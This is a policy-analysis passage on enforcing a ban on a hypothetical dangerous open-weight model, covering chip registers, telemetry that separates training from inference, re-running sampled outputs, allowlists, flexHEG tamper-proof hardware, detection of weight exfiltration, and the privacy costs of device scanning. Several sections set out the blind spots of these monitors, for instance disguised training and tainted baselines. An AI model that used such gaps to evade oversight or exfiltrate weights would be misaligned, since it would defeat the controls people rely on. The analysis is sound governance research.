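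RAND acknowledges that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a 4 GB model would take 14 months, and a single researcher's monthly quota would be enough to do it in four months. The limits also don't protect the developer's training methods. A later RAND report notes that these can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, although a rival would still need the computing power to use them.

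This protection depends on the developer controlling every copy and every connection through which a copy could leave. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them from hubs, and thousands of people hold copies on networks without such limits. RAND left public models out of its study because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value.

A government could not get the same protection by limiting data use on home internet connections. Downloading K3 uses as much data as watching about 350 films, which might stand out in one household's usage. But downloading the 4-bit copy of Heron uses only as much as 11 films, so a limit low enough to stop it would also cut off families who watch a film every few days.

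## Can a prohibited model be detected while it runs?

Inspectors with access to a data centre can usually tell whether its chips are training a model or running one, and they can check which model produced a sample of recorded answers. But they have no reliable way to find a prohibited model running on a few chips they don't know about, and a few chips are enough to run most open-weight models.

Many proposals would monitor chips instead of files because chips, unlike weights, are hard to copy. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A government could count chips as they leave a few factories.

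### Finding the chips

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to find their countries' large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. This would apply to any cluster above 16 "H100-equivalents" (the combined speed of 16 Nvidia H100 chips), worth about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Some owners of small clusters would have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

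Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the limit partly because of the treaty's training limits. Sixteen H100s could reach the level that requires monitoring in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They expect that governments could easily find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

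Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and check the operators' records. If they couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for the updates that a large training run has to send between groups.

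None of this would stop a data centre from running Heron, the imaginary model that helps novices make pathogens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control *inference*, the running of a trained model, as well as training, and that this would require more invasive measures. They want the treaty in place before anyone trains such a model. They think governments can't feasibly prevent people from using weights that developers have already released.

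### What cloud companies know

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips, which chips they rent and for how long. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an earlier proposal that cloud companies should act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. A law could require these companies to check customers' identities, keep records of the work each customer runs, and report unusually large rentals.

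Such a law would be more useful against Kimi K3 than against Heron. A new customer who rents 32 H100s to run K3 might attract attention, but one who rents three to run Heron looks like thousands of others. The authority would also need to combine records from different cloud providers to see everything a customer had rented. Even so, identity checks could deter some people, and they would give police records to check after a tip.

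Cloud providers already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Mining is easier to detect than a prohibited model, though, because it differs from most other computing, while a prohibited model does much the same arithmetic as a lawful one.

### Telling training from inference

Training differs from inference because the computer also works backwards through the model and updates the weights. These extra stages change how much power a chip uses from moment to moment.

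Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to recognise workloads from nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable. Both teams used labelled examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different.

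| Experiment | Chips tested | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types | 98.2% correct, including disguised training | Detected 43% to 87% of the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% correct | Detected 48% to 88% of the hardest kind, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | Wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of five-second periods | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods |

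None of these methods slows the chips down. But the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust them. The external sensor avoids that problem, although someone has to attach and guard it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a third approach, which infers activity from timing and memory delays without relying on the manufacturer's counters.

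Inspectors using Kimpson's method needn't predict how someone might disguise training, but they do need good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they made the recordings.

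There could also be too many false alarms to investigate. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at that rate, there would be about 27,000 a day.

The larger problem for a ban on Heron is that these methods would correctly label it as inference, like any lawful chatbot. Rahman and Tajdari mention another system, WAVE, that can tell families of inference work apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. But WAVE makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run, and it might not distinguish Heron from a lawful model with the same design.

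The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful to regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer, and that researchers do not yet have a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check which model a data centre ran by repeating some of its work. The operator records each prompt, each answer and the model it claims to have used. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the prompts on a trusted copy of that model and compare the answers.

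The comparison is difficult because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their hardware and how busy they are. In one test, a model with its random choices switched off received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish this harmless variation from a real change of model.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Much of the software that runs these models then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can add exactly the same noise. For each token, the inspector calculates:

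margin = highest total − total for the token the operator recorded

Suppose the inspector's totals are 7.2 for "red", 7.1 for "blue" and 3.0 for "seven". The margin is 0 if the operator recorded "red" and 0.1 if the operator recorded "blue", a difference that rounding could explain. If the operator recorded "seven", the margin is 4.2, which rounding almost certainly couldn't explain. The inspector averages the margins over many tokens and compares that average with the average for honest operators.

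When the operator was honest and shared the seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a 4-bit copy substituted for the declared model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. They typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change that compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation. The operator does no extra computing, and the inspector can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the operator generated it.

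Accuracy fell when the operator and inspector used different equipment, and for one model with 30 billion weights, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes. The main experiments covered compressed copies, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so they don't show how easily an inspector could detect a light fine-tune of the declared model. An entirely different model should be much easier to detect.

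This check has a big advantage over searching for Heron with a fingerprint, because the inspector doesn't need to recognise Heron or any of its derivatives. The inspector does need a copy of the lawful model that the operator declared, and answers from any other model won't match it. A modest sample can also be enough. If 1% of an operator's recorded answers secretly came from Heron, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

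But an operator who runs Heron might not record the work at all. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors add up the chip time that all the verified work should have taken and check whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. This suits large training runs. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a run at the treaty's prohibited level takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. Running Heron on three H100s for a day takes 72 hours of H100 time, or 0.03% of the daily capacity of a data centre with 10,000 chips, so the accounts would have to be extremely precise to reveal it.

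In principle, a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* could replace the inspector by showing that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that one system would need about 41 days to produce such a proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

### Allowlists and blocklists

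A government could also require chips that refuse to run prohibited models. Such a chip might use a *blocklist* of models it must refuse or an *allowlist* of the only models it may run.

A blocklist interferes less with lawful users, but altered copies wouldn't match it, which is also the weakness of a hash list on a model hub. Exact hashes are useful with an allowlist, because any file that doesn't match an approved model stays blocked. That would include Heron's derivatives, the small model a start-up distilled from Heron, and the foreign rival's model of similar ability.

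Scher favours an allowlist for a different reason. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't easily rule one out. A blocklist therefore leaves a dangerous model legal until testers discover the danger, while an allowlist blocks a model until its developer satisfies the authority that it is safe. The paper is about models that could carry out prohibited AI research, but the argument applies to pathogens too.

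This changes who bears the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the authority still has to decide what to approve. Scher lists three possible grounds for approval: the developer removed dangerous knowledge from the model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, or tested it and found no dangerous abilities. Scher acknowledges that all three are currently unreliable.

An allowlist would also burden many more people. An authority that approved 100 models a day would need more than 12 years to get through the fine-tuned language models that were on Hugging Face in early 2025. Training would need a separate exemption, because every update to the weights produces a new, unapproved model.

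Scher mentions a third possibility, a rule that allows any model below a certain size. This would spare most hobbyists, but it might also allow the start-up's small distilled model.

All these rules require chips that can identify the model they are running, which is difficult because much AI hardware and software is proprietary. The closest precedent is digital rights management, which film and software companies use to block unapproved copies, with a record that Scher describes as poor.

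### Flexible hardware guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called flexHEG, that could enforce rules against running prohibited models. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything entering or leaving the chip. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

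The second processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. If three devices contributed to training a model, for example, their receipts could prove that the total computing stayed below a legal limit without revealing the exact amount or the training data. The device could also enforce rules directly by requiring a current licence, limiting how many chips work together, or blocking use outside an approved location. The owner might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working, and the design could require several governments to approve any change to the rules.

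FlexHEG would be most useful for an unpublished model. The developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips with the safeguards switched on. Scher and Thiergart describe a related method in which a monitored data centre keeps a small but essential part of the model and other computers run the rest. Neither method helps once the full, unencrypted weights are public, because people can run them on chips without FlexHEG.

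A chip also can't detect why someone wants an answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws, which looks the same whether its user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. A flexHEG rule could block Heron for everyone, or for everyone without a licence, but it couldn't block Heron only for people with bad intentions.

Some of the components exist. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the work of a single chip and prove what software it is running. But Petrie and colleagues list a good deal that engineers still had to develop in 2025, including:

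- a suitable open-source design for the second processor
- methods for verifying work spread across many chips
- tamper protection suitable for AI chips, and standards for it
- reliable ways to check complicated rules automatically

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described flexHEG as at an early design stage.

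### Models that run on a few chips

Even perfect monitoring would cover only the chips that governments had found. Scher and Thiergart think controlling inference might be feasible, but very difficult, if a model needed more than about 64 leading AI chips. They think control would probably be infeasible if the model could run on consumer hardware.

Most open-weight models need far fewer than 64 chips. At 4 bits per weight, even a model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of seven H100s. An ordinary server has eight, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. Kimi K3 needs more chips, but people have run it on 16 H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. That cluster would be exactly at the limit, so it would also go unmonitored.

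The treaty's limit makes more sense for training than for running models, because it is based on a chip's speed and not its memory. A slow cluster would take years to train a powerful model, but it can run one if the weights fit in its memory.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might have to lower the limit to eight, but the eight-chip server would still be within it. A much lower limit would be very hard to enforce. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. The limit might also have to keep falling as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a limit of 16 would have to drop below one chip within three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

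Monitoring large clusters could still prevent some harm, because small ones can do less work. A criminal group that wanted to run thousands of copies of Heron to search for software flaws would need many chips for a long time, and would probably have to rent them from a data centre. A group making a pathogen might need only a few hundred answers, which it could get from one server or a few desktop computers. Chip monitoring therefore suits a ban meant to prevent large-scale hacking better than one meant to prevent help with pathogens.

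### What cloud customers would have to reveal

Distinguishing training from inference intrudes little on customers' privacy. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used don't include prompts, answers or weights. Power sensors could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model and reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own sensor took 10 million readings a second, but their program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. A regulator could therefore require slower sensors, which would probably reveal less.

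Re-running work is much more intrusive. The inspector needs the prompts and answers, which might include a law firm's client files or a hospital's patient records. If the customer fine-tuned the model, the inspector also needs the customer's private weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the checks in a data centre that all sides trust, but call this "a tall order" when the sides are rival governments.

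Within one country, the cloud company could do the checks on its own premises. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an isolated server that recomputes a model's answers to detect stolen weights hidden in them, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A similar server could check which model a customer had used and report only mismatches to the authorities. The prompts would stay there, but the cloud company would have to store material that customers who rent whole machines don't normally share with it.

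Scher also considers automatic classifiers that check every prompt and answer for signs of prohibited work. AI companies already do this on their own services. An advantage for a ban on Heron is that the classifiers would screen for dangerous requests to any model. But cloud providers would have to extend the monitoring to rented machines, including machines that customers rent specifically for privacy. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for surveillance and political repression.

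For now, an inspector who wants to confirm which model a customer used will usually need to see some of what the customer asked it. FlexHEG receipts would be less intrusive, because a chip could certify that it had run only approved models and keep the text private. Such chips do not exist yet.

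## What would scanning devices and cloud storage cost in privacy?

Scanning for prohibited weights would intrude little on privacy if done on a public model hub, more in private cloud storage, and most on people's own devices. Model files are large and come in a few known formats, so a program could pick them out without reading anyone's messages. But it would have to check everyone's files to find a few prohibited ones, and to recognise altered copies, it would also have to inspect lawful models closely.

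### Four places to look

| Where the check happens | Whose files it covers | What it can expose | What encryption blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model hub | Everyone who publishes there | Files that anyone can already download | Nothing |
| Private cloud storage | Every customer | Backups, documents and private models | The check, if only the customer has the key |
| The owner's device | Every owner | Potentially everything on the device | Nothing, because the device can open its owner's files |
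| A device in police hands | One suspect | Whatever the police search for, or the whole device | The search, until someone unlocks the device |

Most cloud companies encrypt their customers' files but keep the keys, so they can still scan them. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the customer or the people in a conversation have the keys, so the company can't read the data it stores. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking files on the user's device, before encryption or upload. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) describes the version for messaging apps, which compares each message with a database of illegal content before the user sends it.

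### Apple's 2021 design

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known CSAM in pictures people were uploading to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple designed it to reveal nothing to the company about the pictures of users who weren't uploading known CSAM.

Apple would list a hash only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it. A government that controlled one organisation therefore couldn't, on its own, add the hash of, say, a protest photograph. Every iPhone would carry the same encrypted list, and Apple planned to publish a code that let outsiders check this.

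The phone would compute a hash of each picture with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash function based on a neural network. It would then use the hash and the encrypted list to make a "safety voucher", a sealed package uploaded along with the picture. The phone couldn't read the list, so it couldn't tell whether a picture matched. Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if the picture matched.

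The voucher contained a low-resolution copy of the picture under a second layer of encryption. Apple could open this layer only after an account had produced about 30 matches, because each matching voucher supplied one piece of the key. Apple hid the key in a curve that could be worked out only from that many points, just as a straight line can be worked out only from at least two. Once an account crossed the threshold, the server would run a different hash on the low-resolution copies, and a person would look at any that still matched before Apple reported the account to NCMEC.

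Apple claimed a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging a given account. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million lawful photographs. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. If errors are independent, an account with 5 million photos would have five false matches on average, and the chance of at least 30 would be about

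e⁻⁵ × 5³⁰ / 30! ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

or slightly more once totals above 30 are included. The weak point is independence. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of the same scene might get 40 false matches or none.

Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it. Hours later, the researcher Cory Cornelius made a grey, patterned image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. The company Roboflow then found two pairs of unrelated photographs with matching hashes in ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million pictures. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second hash would catch such collisions. This reasonably answers the fear that someone could frame a stranger with harmless-looking pictures, since a human reviewer would also see that they were harmless. But the collisions showed how quickly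 outsiders could attack a detector once it was on their own devices.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after protests from security researchers and civil liberties groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple's Erik Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to attack it, and that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple had come to share its critics' fear that governments would ask it to scan for other material, and did not give the false-match rate as its reason for dropping the plan.

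In December 2024 a woman whose abuse images still circulate sued Apple on behalf of victims over the decision, arguing that the company had designed a way to find such images and then failed to use it.

### *Bugs in Our Pockets* and its critics

Fourteen security experts set out the main case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). A cloud company that scans its own servers sees only what customers choose to upload, while a scanner on a phone could check anything the phone's owner writes, photographs or saves. Apple limited its scanner to iCloud uploads, but that limit was set in software, so a later update or a new law could change it.

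Abelson and colleagues also argued that such a system replaces searches based on suspicion with bulk searches. Police can already get a warrant to tap a suspect's messages or examine a seized phone. Client-side scanning would check everyone all the time, even though most people aren't suspected of anything. Users couldn't audit a secret list, so they would have to trust whoever controlled it. A corrupt employee, a foreign intelligence service or an abusive partner might misuse the scanner. Criminals could also study it and learn to evade it, so its benefits might fade while the loss of privacy remained.

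Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote a reply of sorts, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), in a personal capacity. They argued that child abuse online takes several forms, which need different tools, and that a design should be judged on its details. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, but accepted that it needed more work. To stop a government from adding political material, for example, the list of pictures to scan for could include only those that several child-protection groups in different countries had agreed on.

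Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, answered in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He doubted that software could reliably recognise grooming or terrorist recruitment in text, and argued that children at risk need local police, social workers and teachers more than automatic scanning.

Levy and Robinson are persuasive about a narrow system for known abuse images, where a match means nearly the same thing in every country. Their safeguards protect users more against secret additions to the list than against a legislature that openly widens it, as it would by banning weights. Requiring agreement between countries would also be a weaker safeguard for weights, because a model like Heron, the imaginary one that helps novices make pathogens, might be illegal in one country and an ordinary business tool in another.

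### Where EU law stands

The European Commission proposed in 2022 letting authorities order scanning even of end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning. Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Denmark, which chaired the member states' talks in late 2025, proposed dropping mandatory detection and making voluntary scanning permanent. Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light* reports that doubts about the technology's accuracy were among the reasons.

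Companies need an exception from EU privacy law to scan messages voluntarily. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception (*Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. In July the member states adopted a new exception (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). It lasts until 3 April 2028 and, at Parliament's insistence, excludes end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily.

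The permanent regulation was still under negotiation in early December. Parliament wanted each search to have a judge's approval, target particular users and look only for known material. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for new images and grooming as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which now chairs the member states' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according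 to the campaigner Patrick Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The last round of talks was due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the interim rules will still apply until 2028.

Neither the interim exception nor the proposed regulation covers weights, so a messaging company that searched private messages for copies of Heron would need a new legal basis.

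### Britain's scanning powers

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order a company to do its best to develop such technology. It must first get a report from an independent expert, warn the company, and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. Before ordering a company to use a particular technology, Ofcom must also consider the effects on privacy and free expression.

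In February, Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that the power was not yet active because nobody had set accuracy standards for the technology. Of more than 800 responses to its consultation, 782 came from a campaign supporting end-to-end encryption. In May, Ofcom sent ministers advice favouring accreditation through audits (MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026)). The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. An accreditor must still approve a product before Ofcom can order anyone to use it, and by early December Ofcom had apparently not issued an order. The power covers only terrorism and child abuse content, so using it against Heron would require new legislation.

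Ofcom has also been tightening its ordinary rules for websites and apps, most recently in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (16 November 2026). Some storage companies may prefer to leave Britain. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* reports that two encrypted services, Krakenfiles and Nippydrive, were withdrawing, though TechRadar could only guess at their reasons. Larger encrypted services, such as Proton Drive, told TechRadar that the new requirements had not affected them.

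### Searching a suspect's device at the border

Britain gives border officers a much narrower power. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller's device contains CSAM can require its owner to unlock it. Software then checks the device against the Child Abuse Image Database, a police collection of millions of known files. The scan takes about 15 seconds and copies nothing from the device. If there is a match, the officer gets an alert but doesn't see the picture. Refusing to unlock the device without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the police can then seize it and copy everything on it.

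In trials with travellers who agreed to a scan, 70% of the 44 devices produced useful intelligence, a third of which concerned child protection. This suggests that searches can be productive when officers have some basis for choosing whom to ask, but the sample is small. About a fifth of the people asked refused, and some of them may have had more to hide.

A similar scan could find exact copies of Heron, and the software could save time by hashing a few of the model's tables of weights instead of the whole file. Officers would find it harder to decide whom to stop. When they search for CSAM, they can look for a history of child abuse offences or suspicious travel, but many owners of Heron would be programmers who had downloaded it for work. The power would be more useful against people who carry abuse-image generators, because officers could use the same grounds for suspicion as they do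 for CSAM.

### When a scan becomes a government search

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a company searches a customer's files and tells the police what it found, officers can generally repeat the company's search without a warrant, but they can't expand it without one.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how easily someone can cross this line. AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to an email and sent the email to NCMEC. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four pictures. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the Tenth Circuit that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that its search had gone beyond AOL's.

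Courts disagree about whether an officer who opens only the matched file needs a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four pictures, but no employee had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open them, because looking at a picture reveals more than a hash match does. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), though it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, because a hash match left little doubt about what they would see.

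If Congress *required* cloud companies or device makers to scan for weights, courts would probably treat the scans as government searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that railways carried out under federal rules. The government could respond by citing drug-dog cases such as *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which the Court held that having a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, because it reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess.

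This argument might work for a scan that detected only known CSAM. It would be weaker for Heron if security researchers or drug companies could lawfully keep copies, because some matches would then reveal lawful possession. The Supreme Court also held in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that bringing a drug dog to someone's front porch is a search, which suggests that judges would protect a computer at home more than a car on the road. A fingerprint match, unlike an exact hash match, also leaves real doubt about what the file is, so police would find it harder to justify a warrantless search, even in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits.

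A voluntary scan would avoid the constitutional problem but might raise a statutory one. The Stored Communications Act limits what companies can disclose about their customers' files. It has an exception for reports of CSAM to NCMEC, and Congress would probably have to add one for prohibited models.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

Bills introduced in several American states in early 2026 would extend similar policing to 3D printers. Washington's House Bill 2321, California's Assembly Bill 2047 and Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal in New York each sought to require new printers to detect and block designs for guns or gun parts. The printer would check its owner's files even if nobody suspected the owner of wrongdoing.

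Many photocopiers already refuse to copy banknotes, which carry a pattern that the machines can recognise. The check rarely affects lawful users, because central banks add the pattern deliberately and few other documents contain it. Gun parts have no such mark. Some look like ordinary tubes, springs and brackets, and a designer can change their shape, so detection depends on guessing what an object is for.

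Copies of Heron already in circulation would also lack a planted mark, so software meant to detect altered copies would have much the same problem as the printer.

The printer bills would probably intrude less on privacy than scanning laptops would, because a printer receives only the designs its owner sends it to print. That advantage would shrink if the printer had to send each design to a company's server for checking. A manufacturer might then have to reveal an unreleased product to print a prototype.

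### What a scan for weights would see

A scanner looking for weights could ignore nearly everything personal. It could skip files smaller than a gigabyte and read only the first few kilobytes of the rest, where the common model formats list the tables of weights inside. This would rule out films, games and backups without reading further. The scanner would have no reason to read messages or look at photographs. To find exact copies of Heron, the device could then compare hashes with a public list and report only a match.

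The scanner would miss small adapters because they fall below the size limit. Lowering the limit would make the scanner open many more files, although it could still reject most of them after reading the beginning.

Finding altered copies would intrude more than finding exact ones. A weight fingerprint such as SELF requires the scanner to read part of every model on the device, and fingerprints based on activations require it to run each model. Either would use the owner's computing time and electricity. If the device sent the fingerprints to a server, an authority could learn which models each person used. That information may be sensitive, for example if someone uses a model designed for people with a particular illness or religion.

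Apple's private matching wouldn't easily work for model fingerprints. Copies of a picture usually had identical NeuralHash codes, so Apple's system only had to check whether two codes were equal. Model fingerprints have to be compared by distance. Cryptographic methods can do this privately too, but they usually need more computation. It would be simpler to store the fingerprints of prohibited models on every device and compare them there. That would be acceptable if the list was public anyway, but it would also let outsiders study the detector, as they did with NeuralHash.

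Apple's threshold is even harder to reuse. People who collect abuse images often have many, so Apple could wait for 30 matches and still expect to find serious collectors. Someone who wants Heron needs only one copy, so a scanner would have to act on a single match.

Suppose a billion devices each hold ten large model files, and the scanner wrongly flags one lawful file in a million:

1,000,000,000 × 10 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000 false flags

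If the scanner flagged a device only after finding two matches on it, it would probably produce no false flags, but it would miss almost everyone who had a single copy of Heron.

Ten files per device is a high estimate, because most people have no models on their computers. But an error rate of one in a million is far lower than researchers have shown for most fingerprints. At one in 10,000, the same scan would produce a million false flags. The scan would also flag people who had real copies but had done nothing dangerous. If 100,000 devices contained Heron and 1,000 of their owners wanted to make a pathogen, fewer than 1% of the flags would lead to one of those people, even at the lower error rate.

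A mistaken flag can have lasting consequences. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. The software was looking for new abuse images, which is more error-prone than matching known ones. Recognising an altered model also requires this kind of judgement rather than a match to a known file.

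### Costs to researchers and businesses

Checking a flagged model could be more intrusive than the original scan. An Apple reviewer would have looked at a small copy of a picture, but a model reviewer would need the weights themselves or would have to run the model on the owner's machine. A drug company's fine-tuned model may contain years of research and be able to reproduce passages from confidential documents, and a hobbyist's model may have been trained on private letters. The owner would have to give the reviewer access to this material to prove that the model was lawful.

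Even if the law let security researchers keep prohibited models, a scanner would flag their machines every time unless the authority kept a register of exempt devices. Thieves could use that register to find dangerous models. A scanner that blocked files automatically could also interrupt emergency work like Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in.

Some people who want very strict controls on AI also reject scanning at home. Scher and colleagues, for example, regard monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable. Under their draft treaty, someone with a copy of Heron on a home computer would be left alone unless the police had another reason to investigate.
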